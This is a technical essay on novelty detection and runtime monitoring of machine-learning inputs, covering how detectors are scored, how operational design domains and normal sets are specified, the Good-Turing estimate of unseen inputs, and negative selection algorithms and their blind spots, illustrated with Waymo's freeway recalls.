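# Detecting unfamiliar inputs with models of normal data

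## What novelty detectors do and how they are scored

Novelty detection means picking out inputs unlike those a system normally receives. A novelty detector compares each new input with a stored description of normal inputs and raises an alarm when the fit is poor. Its builder bases that description on a normal set, a collection of examples that somebody has judged acceptable. Banks use novelty detectors to catch odd card payments, and manufacturers use them to find damaged goods. A novelty detector can also serve as a runtime monitor, a component that checks a deployed system's inputs or internal state while it runs and can trigger a fallback, such as handing control to a person. People may rely on such a monitor for their safety. Its weak point is the normal set, because no collection holds every acceptable input, and an acceptable input missing from the set can set off the same alarm as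 a dangerous one.

Waymo's driverless taxis illustrate what such a monitor would be for. In April 2026 the company reviewed six events in Phoenix in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones. On May 18 seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its recall notice to the US road-safety regulator for 3,871 cars. All of them had new software by June 29. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced a ban on Waymo's freeway driving. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that three more cars had entered a closure on Highway 101, and that the department cited "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections.

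Waymo said in the notice that the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A novelty detector could plausibly help with the first problem but would do little about the second. Waymo did not mention training data in the notice, so it is unclear whether the data lacked closures like these. The case is relevant because the cars carried on at speed.

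An image classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs divides a total probability of 1 between those two labels, leaving none for "neither". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such a classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. High confidence means that one known label fits much better than the other, even if both fit badly.

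Training a second classifier to spot failures is difficult because the failures are hard to collect. The work-zone recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and the earlier ones concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, chains and gates, utility poles, and towed vehicles. A failure classifier trained on those earlier recalls would have had no freeway closure in its training data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes anomalies as rare, usually unlabelled, and so varied that a complete model of them is hard to learn. Normal data, by contrast, accumulate without special effort. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) made a similar case about computer viruses. Most scanners of the time searched for patterns already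 known when the software shipped, which left machines open to any new kind of attack.

Modelling only normal data causes problems when those data change, as Ruff and colleagues also note. New lighting or a camera from another manufacturer can shift every input slightly, and a detector built on the old data will then raise false alarms.

### Two ways to store what is normal

A novelty detector can store either the patterns to allow or the patterns to reject. Esponda, Forrest and Helman (2004) call these positive and negative detection.

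If a pump has two sensors that each read from 0 to 10, every state of the pump is a point in a square. Suppose the normal set is forty readings, scattered between 2 and 4 on both axes. For positive detection, the builder draws a circle of radius 1.5 around (3, 3), which contains all of them, and the detector raises an alarm for any reading outside the circle. One-class classifiers, which learn from normal examples alone, mostly use a more flexible version of this method.

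For negative detection, the builder scatters small discs at random over the square and removes any that cover one of the forty readings. The remaining discs fill the space around the cluster, and a new reading that lands in any of them sets off the alarm. This is a small example of negative selection. Researchers in that field call each remaining disc a "detector", a word that elsewhere means the whole alarm system.

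A reading at (8, 7) lies far outside the circle, and with enough discs it also lies inside a surviving disc, so both methods flag it. With too few discs, there may be none covering the corner near (9, 1), and the disc method would then miss a faulty reading there that the circle would catch.

Both methods also raise false alarms when the normal set leaves out some normal conditions. Suppose the pump runs well under heavy load, with readings near (7, 3), but all forty stored readings come from a quiet week. The circle excludes that region, and the discs cover it because no stored reading there caused them to be removed. The operator gets a false alarm with either method. Adding discs or refining the circle won't prevent it, because the normal set contains no readings from heavy load.

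Heavy load is an unseen normal input, meaning it is acceptable but of a kind the normal set happens to lack. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different process, such as a cracked valve. Ruff and colleagues make a similar distinction using cats as the normal class. A dog comes from another distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare cat breed, is an improbable sample from the normal one. They add that the methods for finding the two are essentially the same, since both fall where normal data are sparse. A detector that measures only this sparsity cannot separate them.

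### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors first compute a novelty score, a number that rises as an input fits the stored model of normal less well. For the pump, the distance from (3, 3) will do. The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm, here 1.5. (Some authors use scores that fall with novelty, which reverses the inequality and changes nothing else.)

Ruff and colleagues give the general form. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of normal data at the point x, roughly how often normal inputs turn up near it. The anomalies are then the set

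A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ},

where τ is a small cut-off on the density. Taking −log p⁺(x) as the novelty score gives the same rule, with the threshold at −log τ. The rule rests on an assumption that normal data concentrate in a small region. A standard bell curve stretches to infinity in both directions, yet about 95% of it lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so a detector that flags everything outside that interval flags about 5% of normal inputs. Here the density is a known formula. In most applications nobody knows p⁺, and the builder has to estimate it from the normal set.

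To score a detector, a tester runs it on inputs whose origin is known and counts the results. Suppose the test uses 1,000 normal inputs and 100 out-of-distribution ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Out-of-distribution | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, which here is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it flags, which here is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The two rates need to be read together, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%. Of the 130 inputs flagged in this test, 80 (about 62%) are out-of-distribution, and that share would drop sharply if such inputs were rarer.

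The false alarm rate is also easier to know in advance than the detection rate. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, treat the problem as a game between a builder and an adversary. The builder tries to let through as few foreign inputs as possible without exceeding a given false alarm rate, and the adversary chooses where the foreign inputs come from. The false alarm rate depends only on the detector and the normal distribution, so the builder can estimate it from normal data held back from training. The detection rate also depends on the adversary's choice, so the 80% in the table describes only those hundred test inputs, and a different hundred could give 30%.

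Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Plotting the first against the second at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Most papers report the area under this curve, the AUROC, which equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random normal one. For example, if four normal inputs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, and three out-of-distribution inputs score 1.1, 2.0 and 3.1, there are twelve pairs to compare. The out-of-distribution input scores higher in every pair except 1.1 against 1.4, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

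Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used it to detect dogs as unfamiliar. They scored each picture by how far its features, the numbers inside the network that represent it, lay from the features of the training classes. The AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Training never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily.

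AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1%, which may be the only setting an operator would accept.

### Three things "unfamiliar" can mean

To calculate any of these rates, the tester must know which inputs should set off an alarm, and researchers disagree about that. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several targets for detection, three of which matter for a safety check.

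An input can show a new kind of object, such as a frog presented to a cat-and-dog classifier. Many papers call this semantic shift. An input can also show a familiar object under new conditions, such as a cat in fog or a cat seen through a failing camera, which is usually called covariate shift. Guérin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope if the model gets it wrong, whatever it looks like. A model's scope is the set of inputs it answers correctly, so replacing the model changes which inputs are worth flagging, even if the data stay the same.

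A classifier always makes an error on a new kind of object if it has no label for it. With other kinds of change, it may still classify an unfamiliar input correctly. To demonstrate this, Guérin and colleagues brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded how often a network classified them correctly. Accuracy was 0.937 on the original images, 0.804 at brightness factor 2, 0.552 at factor 3 and 0.379 at factor 4. These figures don't identify a brightness at which the images become out-of-distribution.

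A monitor that flags every image at factor 2 and passes every original would be a perfect detector of changed conditions, with an AUROC of 1. But on an equal mix of the two, the network would have classified about 80 of every 100 flagged images correctly. The monitor would also miss the network's errors on the originals, about six in every 100, which make up roughly a quarter of all the errors in the mix. After comparing six monitors across 54 test scenarios, Guérin and colleagues concluded that very good results on out-of-distribution tests can give a false impression of safety.

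Researchers disagree most about whether changed conditions should count as out-of-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025), a detection method for image classifiers, counts only new classes, because a classifier should be able to cope with a known object in poor light. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues instead that some changes damage an image so badly that the task no longer has a proper answer, and that the system should then discard the prediction. Both positions seem right about their own examples. Mild fog and a blacked-out lens are both covariate shift, so an engineer can't use that term alone to decide which should stop a self-driving car.

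*TrustLoRA* (2025) avoids the dispute by setting a wider target, failure detection, in which the system accepts only correctly classified inputs from known classes. This is closer to what an operator wants from a safety check. Guérin and colleagues likewise recommend scoring monitors on the errors they catch, which is easy with labelled test data. The recommendation is sound for the situations those data cover, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to collect, the same limit that makes a catalogue of failures unattractive.

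Waymo's flooded-road recall shows that a system can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. According to the notice filed with NHTSA (2026) in May, the cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. If so, a novelty alarm would have added little unless it also stopped the car.

### Where the terms come from

Statisticians were looking for outliers long before runtime monitors existed. El-Yaniv and Nisenson trace explicit work on the problem back to Grubbs, who in 1969 calculated cut-offs for outliers in bell-curve samples, and to Minter, who in 1975 appears to have been the first to write about "single-class classification". Minter assumed that the builder could estimate the overall mix of inputs and the share belonging to the class of interest, which nearly reduces the problem to ordinary two-class classification. Later work mostly drops that assumption. The name "one-class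 classification" came into use in the 1990s, including in a 1996 article by Moya and Hush.

Two 1994 publications brought the idea closer to its present use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop explained that industry hesitated to rely on neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop named novel inputs as an important potential source of error, proposed a way to measure how novel an input is, and tested it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

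Forrest and colleagues based their detector on the immune system. The body produces T cells with widely varied receptors and destroys most of those that react strongly to its own tissue, so the remaining cells react mainly to what is foreign. Forrest's group similarly generated random strings of bits and discarded those that matched a protected file. If the file later matched one of the remaining strings, they treated the match as evidence of tampering. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer system. Later work kept the immunological word "self" for the normal set.

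The "self" that Forrest's group used was a file, which they assumed to be clean at the start and fairly stable afterwards. They could store every string in it, and any other string counted as foreign by definition. Bishop, by contrast, had only a sample of the ways in which oil can acceptably flow through a pipe. Anyone building a monitor for a road also has only a sample of what is normal.

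## Specifying what counts as normal and estimating what the sample missed

A builder who has only a sample of normal inputs needs something to compare it with. Engineers use an operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions under which they intend the system to work. For a driving system, it might list motorways, daylight, and rain up to some limit. The builder uses this statement first to decide which inputs to collect and later to find which are missing.

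### Writing down the domain

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe how to define the domain of an aviation component that learns from data. They sort the domain's parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature and wind, or brightness and blur for a camera. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude and pitch. Health parameters cover the wear and failures that the system has to tolerate. For each parameter, engineers specify a range of allowed values and, where it matters, how often each value occurs.

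Their worked example is a component used during take-off. Its domain covers Mach numbers (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Some combinations inside those ranges are impossible. For instance, an aircraft can't stand still at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high. The engineers also have too few recorded take-offs from below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. If the designers meant to include them, the written range is wrong, and a monitor built on it would flag acceptable take-offs until someone raised the limit to 0.5.

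EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, adopted a similar scheme in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The applicant defines the parameters, including any whose range depends on the value of another. Subject experts then review the list for correctness and completeness, and consider conditions that have no simple numerical range, such as the weather or the time of year. EASA wrote the concept paper in anticipation of future rules, and it is not binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and in June 2026 it opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment, extending it to more automated systems (EASA, 2026). For a conference that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions that aviation authorities could ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and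 how the operator will detect drift in the data.

Expert review has limits. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that the ranges of some parameters are evident, while the connections between parameters are often "almost impossible to define beforehand". They therefore derive the domain from recorded operation. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at xᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines these functions into one affinity,

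α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

and counts x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a cut-off. If two recorded conditions contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest contribute nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

This method is close to a one-class classifier for operating conditions, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on its sample in the same way. If every recorded flight took place in summer, the derived domain leaves out winter, and comparing the flights with that domain will not reveal the gap. The method can uncover interactions that experts missed, but somebody has to decide separately what the system is for.

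Cameras add a further difficulty because a written limit on visibility or distance to the runway doesn't determine which images the camera will deliver. An image can therefore satisfy every limit and still be unlike anything in the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the domain.

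### Choosing which fields to record

A detector works on a record r(x) of the input x, and this record usually leaves something out. If r(x) = r(y), every detector built on those records gives x and y the same novelty score, so no threshold can separate them.

Early immune-inspired network detectors had this problem. Hofmeyr and colleagues began applying negative selection to network traffic in the 1990s, storing each connection as a string of 49 bits. *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, 2006) describes the encoding. Eight bits identify the local computer, 32 hold the other computer's address, one marks which of the two is the server, and eight give the type of service. The string does not record what the computers sent each other.

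Stibor objected that many attacks can be detected only from the contents of the traffic. His examples come from Snort, a program that searches traffic for known attack patterns. One rule catches a database worm by a fixed run of bytes. Another catches an attack on a mail server in which a logged-in user sends a malformed request containing a field of more than a thousand characters. When the same user reads mail normally, they connect from the same address to the same service, so both sessions produce the same 49 bits. Because the ordinary session belongs in the normal set, negative selection has to discard any stored pattern that would match the attack. Stibor considered a simple firewall with logging sufficient for misuse that is visible in addresses and ports.

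Coarse records also make a normal set look small and complete. Hofmeyr's group logged 2.3 million connections over 50 days, filtered them to 1.5 million, and extracted 3,900 distinct strings. Stibor called this degree of reduction unrealistic, calculating that 254 local computers contacting 254 servers on 500 ports could produce over 32 million combinations. However, a real office network may use only a tiny fraction of those possible combinations. A later experiment by Balthrop and colleagues is more worrying because its training data contained 131 distinct strings and its test data 551, so at least 420 test strings were new. We can't tell from the counts alone how many of those came from attacks.

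Each added field divides the normal inputs more finely, so the same sample covers a smaller share of the combinations. Kim and Bentley, who criticised the address-and-port encoding before Stibor did, tried a richer encoding and found that it made generating detectors at random impractical.

Kaakai and colleagues describe a similar limitation in the take-off example, where the only recorded fields are altitude and Mach number. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The component can then receive a pair of values that looks ordinary but is wrong for the conditions. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect such inputs in operation, since engineers who could detect them would already have added the missing parameter to the domain. They recommend searching more thoroughly for parameters during design and checking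 the component's output in case the bad input pushes it out of range.

### Comparing the sample with the domain

EASA expects applicants to show that their data are complete, meaning that they cover the domain, and representative, meaning that they follow the right distribution. One check it suggests for completeness is to divide each parameter's range into steps, which cuts the domain into boxes, and count the data points in each box. Altitude and Mach number with ten steps each give 100 boxes, and an empty one is easy to investigate. Ten parameters with five steps each give 9,765,625 boxes, and a sample of 10,000 inputs could occupy only about 0.1% of them. EASA accepts that applicants will have to assess completeness case by case, with a good deal of expert judgement.

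Standard statistical tests can check representativeness by comparing the distribution of a recorded parameter, such as time of day, with the expected distribution. This requires knowing the expected distribution, and EASA names the lack of reliable information about it as a major difficulty. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) checks representativeness before completeness, because adding data to correct the distribution also changes which combinations the sample covers and would invalidate an earlier completeness check.

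*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two related measures that de Gelder and colleagues use in road research. The first is the share of the domain that the recorded driving scenarios cover, and a low value is a reason to collect more data. The second is the share of the driving data that fits the existing catalogue of scenario types, and a low value suggests that the catalogue is incomplete.

### Four ways a normal set goes wrong

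Some omissions happen by chance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in so few training images that the model may not learn it. Other signs may not appear at all. If a type of input makes up a share p of normal inputs, a sample of n independent inputs will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a type that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, this probability is 0.37 for a sample of 10,000 and 0.05 for a sample of 30,000.

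Collecting a larger sample doesn't help when the collection process excludes an entire condition, such as the pump under heavy load. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. If a team keeps its test cars indoors whenever the roads are icy, its normal set will contain no icy roads, however far the cars drive.

When abnormal examples contaminate the training data, the detector tends to make the opposite error and accept inputs it should flag. Forrest's group could assume a clean file, but nobody can be sure that a log from a live network is clean. Recording errors have a similar effect. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling mistake that changes a reading of 20,000 feet to 2,000 feet, which makes it look like part of an ordinary take-off. Cleaning the data is also risky, and EASA lists the removal of "presupposed outliers" among the sources of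 error. An engineer who deletes the strangest 1% of a log will probably delete rare but acceptable inputs along with the faults.

Even a good set of normal data can go out of date. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a camera mounting that loosens and starts to vibrate, and of more rain than the designers planned for. Change can cause false alarms, and it can also hide faults. After a refit, a pump reading that used to be normal may indicate a fault, and a detector built on the old readings will not flag it. EASA therefore asks how confident the applicant is that the data still apply to the period of intended use.

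### The Good-Turing estimate

Of these four defects, chance omission is the one that a builder can estimate from the sample alone. The evidence lies in the types of input that turned up exactly once. If there are many of them, other types of similar rarity probably didn't turn up at all. Alan Turing devised an estimate based on this idea, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. With n logged inputs, of which N₁ belong to types seen exactly once,

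P(the next input is of an unseen type) ≈ N₁/n.

Suppose a builder logs 10,000 normal inputs, sorts them into types, and finds 120 types that appear only once. The estimated share of normal inputs that belong to unseen types is then 120/10,000, or 1.2%. If the detector flags every unseen type, those inputs alone will produce a false alarm rate of about 1.2%.

The formula works because an input removed at random from the log can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when it was the only example, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 inputs. If the inputs are independent and type i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of N₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected chance of meeting a new type after n inputs is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The two sums differ by less than 1/n, which here is 0.01 percentage points.

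Random variation matters more, with an approximate standard error of √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 50, the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points, so a reasonable range for the unseen share is roughly 0.9% to 1.5%.

The builder doesn't need to know how many types exist, and can't work out the number from the formula. A share of 1.2% could consist of 120 types that each occur once in 10,000 inputs, or 1,200 types that each occur once in 100,000.

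### Where the estimate fails

The probabilities in the derivation describe how inputs entered the log. If the logging ran from June to August, snow-covered roads could not appear in it. They add nothing to N₁, so the estimate stays at 1.2% however many new types of input winter brings. Suppose that in January 30% of normal inputs show winter conditions absent from the log, and the rest follow the summer mix. The true share of January inputs that belong to unseen types is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.012, or about 31%. Another summer of logging would probably lower the estimate further but leave the 30% unchanged. The builder can find this gap only by comparing the log's dates with the written domain, and only if the written domain specifies the season.

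Inputs that arrive in runs break the assumption of independence. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 video frames cover about five and a half minutes of driving. Each passing lorry appears in dozens of frames, so hardly any type occurs only once and the estimate falls close to zero, even though the camera has filmed a single stretch of road. Taking one frame from each of many trips avoids most of this problem. Deleting duplicates makes the estimate too high. In a list of 3,900 distinct strings, like the one Hofmeyr's group extracted, every string appears once, so the formula gives 100%. Christensen and colleagues also merge near-identical records, but they count how many went into each, and the estimate needs those counts.

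Contamination can also raise the figure, because a fault is often the only one of its kind in the log. If 30 of the 120 single examples turn out to be faults, removing them gives a corrected estimate of 90/9,970, or 0.9%. A person can usually check 120 inputs by hand.

The estimate also depends on how the builder sorts inputs into types. If the builder sorts the 10,000 inputs by weather alone, they might fall into a few large groups, none with only one example, and the estimate would be zero. If every distinct image counts as its own type, almost all types occur once and the estimate is close to 100%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The recorded fields also limit how the builder can sort inputs. With 49-bit connection records, a new mail program that contacts a familiar server does not count as a new type.

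A sensible rule groups inputs that the detector would treat alike, so that an unseen type is likely to raise an alarm. This works only approximately for detectors with smooth boundaries, which may accept an unseen type that resembles a stored one. The builder should fix the rule before counting, because merging types can lower N₁ but never raise it.

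## Generating detectors for everything outside the normal set

In negative selection, a detector is a single stored pattern, and a working system holds dozens or thousands of them. Forrest and colleagues showed in 1994 that a fairly small random collection of detectors catches most random changes to a file, even though almost every possible input is outside the normal set.

### The 1994 algorithm

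The program first cuts the protected data into strings of equal length. In the group's own small example, a file of 32 bits becomes eight strings:

0010 1000 1001 0000 0100 0010 1001 0011

The program then generates random candidates of the same length, say 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. It discards 1000 and 1001 because they match normal strings in the file, and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. It then repeatedly compares the file with these detectors. If someone changes one bit of the last string, turning 0011 into 0111, the new string matches a detector and the program reports a change.

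Because the program treats the file as an unordered collection of strings, it cannot detect deletions or changes of order. Forrest and colleagues pointed out that a virus built entirely from strings in the host file would also go undetected. They thought such a virus would be very difficult to write, but as a precaution they suggested cutting the file into strings of a different length on each computer.

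### Partial matching

With exact comparison, a 32-bit detector would recognise only one of 4.3 billion possible strings. Forrest's group therefore used the r-contiguous rule, under which two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. With r = 2, 1100 matches 0000 because they agree in the third and fourth positions, but 1101 does not match 0000 because they agree only in the third. A smaller r lets each detector match more strings, but it also makes a candidate detector more likely to match a normal string, which would make it useless.

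A later variant, the r-chunk rule, uses shorter detectors. An r-chunk detector consists of a position and r bits, and it ignores the rest of the string. The detector 2|011, for instance, matches any string with 011 starting at the second position. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On Permutation Masks in Hamming Negative Selection*, compare the two rules on six normal strings of five bits:

01011, 01100, 01110, 10010, 10100, 11100

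With r = 3, each string contains three overlapping windows of three bits, starting at positions 1, 2 and 3. A chunk can be a detector if no normal string has the chunk's bits in the same window.

| Window starts at | Bits that occur in normal strings | Bits available for detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010, 011, 100, 101, 111 | 000, 001, 110 |
| 2 | 001, 010, 101, 110, 111 | 000, 011, 100 |
| 3 | 010, 011, 100, 110 | 000, 001, 101, 111 |

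The last column contains all ten possible chunk detectors. An r-contiguous detector has to be a complete five-bit string whose three windows all come from that column. Only five strings qualify: 00000, 00001, 00111, 11000 and 11001.

Chunks can catch everything that full-length detectors catch, and sometimes more. For example, the chunk 3|101 matches 01101. A full-length detector ending in 101 would have 010 or 110 as its middle window, and both occur in normal strings, so no valid r-contiguous detector can match 01101.

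### How many detectors, and how many attempts

The calculation starts with m, the probability that two random strings match. In the group's main experiment the strings had 32 bits and r was 8. A run of eight agreements starts at the first position with probability 1/256. At each of the 24 later starting positions it also needs a disagreement just before it, which makes the probability 1/512. Adding these gives 13/256, or 0.0508. The exact value is 0.0502, because the sum double-counts pairs of strings with two separate runs. For binary strings of length L the approximation is

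m ≈ 2⁻ʳ × [(L − r)/2 + 1].

If there are k detectors and they match independently, a random changed string escapes all of them with probability

f = (1 − m)ᵏ ≈ e⁻ᵐᵏ, so k ≈ −ln f / m.

For a target miss rate of 10%, k is 2.303/0.0502, which rounds up to 46 detectors.

Finding those 46 is harder. A random candidate survives comparison with n normal strings with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so the expected number of candidates is

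k / (1 − m)ⁿ = −ln f / [m(1 − m)ⁿ].

Forrest and colleagues tested these formulas on random data, running 1,000 trials per setting. In each trial, they generated 46 detectors, replaced one normal string with a random one, and checked whether any detector matched the new string.

| Normal strings | Candidates generated (mean) | Changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 91.5% |
| 64 | 1,253 | 87.6% |
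| 128 | 34,915 | 84.3% |

The formula predicted 33,561 candidates for 128 strings, close to the observed mean. At that rate, protecting a 512-byte file takes more than 700 failed candidates for each successful one. The number of candidates doubles with every 13 or 14 additional normal strings, and 1,000 random strings would require about 10²⁴. Stibor applied the formula to the 32 million possible connections of an office network, with 49-bit strings and r = 12, and found that generating a single detector would take about 10⁶⁶⁷⁸¹ attempts.

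The detectors also caught a smaller share of changes than the 90.6% that the formula predicts for 46 detectors. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, attribute such shortfalls to overlap between detectors. As the normal set grows, fewer valid detectors remain, so the chosen ones are more alike and together cover less.

Forrest's group had concluded that 46 detectors could protect a data set of any size, since n doesn't appear in the formula for k. That is wrong for large sets. Detectors that separate normal strings from the rest must carry information about the normal strings, and D'haeseleer and colleagues calculated how much. For n random normal strings of L bits, the number of L-bit detectors must be at least

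n × log₂(1/f) / L.

With 32-bit strings and a 10% miss rate, this minimum rises above 46 at about 440 normal strings. It is 3,245 for 31,250 strings, which total a million bits.

The method did better on real files. Forrest's group infected a small DOS program of 655 strings with a simple virus. With r = 9, ten detectors caught the infection in all 100 trials, and two detectors caught it in 73% of them. The virus had introduced about 76 abnormal strings, so each detector had many chances to match one. When the group altered only one instruction in a different program, 50 detectors caught the change in 38% of trials and 100 detectors in 76%. A tester therefore needs to know how many strings an attack changes to estimate the miss rate per attack from the miss rate per string.

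### Removing the exponential cost

Guessing detectors at random wastes computation because the normal strings already determine which detectors are valid. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* (D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman, 1996) uses dynamic programming to pick valid r-contiguous detectors directly. Dynamic programming solves a large counting problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones.

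The six-string example is small enough to do by hand. Starting from the right, each third window gets a count of 1 if it is available and 0 if it occurs in a normal string. An available second window gets the sum of the counts of the two windows that can follow it, which keep its last two bits and add a 0 or a 1:

- 000 can continue to 000 or 001, both available, so its count is 2.
- 011 can continue to 110, which is normal, or 111, so its count is 1.
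- 100 can continue to 000 or 001, so its count is 2.

The same step gives counts of 2, 1 and 2 for the first windows 000, 001 and 110. These add up to 5, the number of r-contiguous detectors found earlier. To generate a detector at random, the program draws a number from 1 to 5 and follows the counts from left to right to the corresponding string, so it never has to discard a candidate.

For fixed L and r, the running time now grows only in proportion to the numbers of normal strings and detectors. But the table of counts has (L − r + 1) × 2ʳ entries, which is 6,400 for 32-bit strings with r = 8 and too many for any computer to store with r = 64. D'haeseleer and colleagues also designed a slower "greedy" version, which chooses each new detector to match as many uncovered strings as possible. In their 1997 tests, it needed 8% to 41% fewer detectors than the independence formula predicts.

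Stibor reviewed five generation algorithms in 2006 and found that all of them needed time or memory exponential in r. He also rewrote the task as a logic problem. Each r-bit window of each normal string becomes a clause, which requires the detector to differ from the normal string in at least one of those r bits. A valid detector is any string that satisfies all the clauses. Since problems of this general form are hard, he suspected that generating every detector takes at least 2ʳ steps, but he did not prove it.

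Even if he was right, a program doesn't need to list every detector. *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection* (Elberfeld and Textor, 2009) showed how to build a compressed representation of the whole detector set in polynomial time for both matching rules. In *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification* (2011), they replaced the detectors with an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. Building the automaton takes time at most proportional to n × L × r × the number of symbols in the alphabet. Checking a new string takes time proportional to its length.

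An automaton can represent a huge set of strings because many strings share the same path through it. In *Weighted Negative Selection*, a bachelor's thesis that Textor supervised, Lucassen (2022) describes how to build one for the r-contiguous rule. The automaton tracks its position in the string and how many consecutive symbols have just matched a given normal string. Once that count reaches r, it accepts the string whatever follows. Combining the automata for all the normal strings gives the set of invalid candidates, and subtracting that set from all possible strings leaves the valid detectors.

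A complete set of chunk detectors flags a string exactly when one of its windows never occurs at that position in the normal set. The program can therefore get the same result even more simply by storing the windows that do occur at each position, shown in the middle column of the table above, and flagging any string that has a different one. For 128 strings of 32 bits with r = 8, it stores at most 3,200 windows. This is a form of positive detection. It provides complete coverage, but doesn't allow each computer to have its own small random set of detectors, as the original scheme did.

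This shortcut does not work for every kind of detector. *Negative selection algorithms without generating detectors* proves that, for any type of detector, a program can efficiently simulate the full detector set if and only if it can efficiently answer an associated yes-or-no question.

The program in Textor's *Negative Selection Algorithms* also counts how many detectors match an input, which gives a novelty score instead of a plain alarm. In the six-string example, 00000 matches three chunks, 01101 matches one, and every normal string scores 0.

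### Holes

The ten chunks in the example flag 23 of the 32 possible five-bit strings. Six of the other nine are the normal strings. The remaining three, 10011, 01010 and 11110, are holes, because they lie outside the normal set but no valid detector can match them.

The string 10011 is a hole because any chunk that matches it also matches a normal string. Its first two windows, 100 and 001, occur in the normal string 10010, and its third, 011, occurs in another normal string, 01011. The other two holes arise in the same way. Any string made of overlapping pieces of normal strings, each in its original position, escapes detection. Under the r-contiguous rule there are six holes, these three plus 01101, 10101 and 11101.

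Adding detectors cannot remove a hole. When D'haeseleer and colleagues added detectors for a real program file of about a million strings in 1997, the miss rate dropped quickly, then levelled off above zero. Four computers with independent detectors that each miss half of all changes would together miss about 6%. But if all four use the same matching rule, they have the same holes, so they will all miss any change that falls in one.

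Whether a hole does harm depends on what the strings represent. D'haeseleer and colleagues wrote that holes can be "a blessing instead of a curse", because they tend to lie close to normal strings. Someone monitoring a running program would probably want to tolerate small deviations from its normal behaviour. Holes are a bigger problem for someone looking for viruses in a program file, because virus code also consists of machine instructions and resembles the normal strings more than random bits do.

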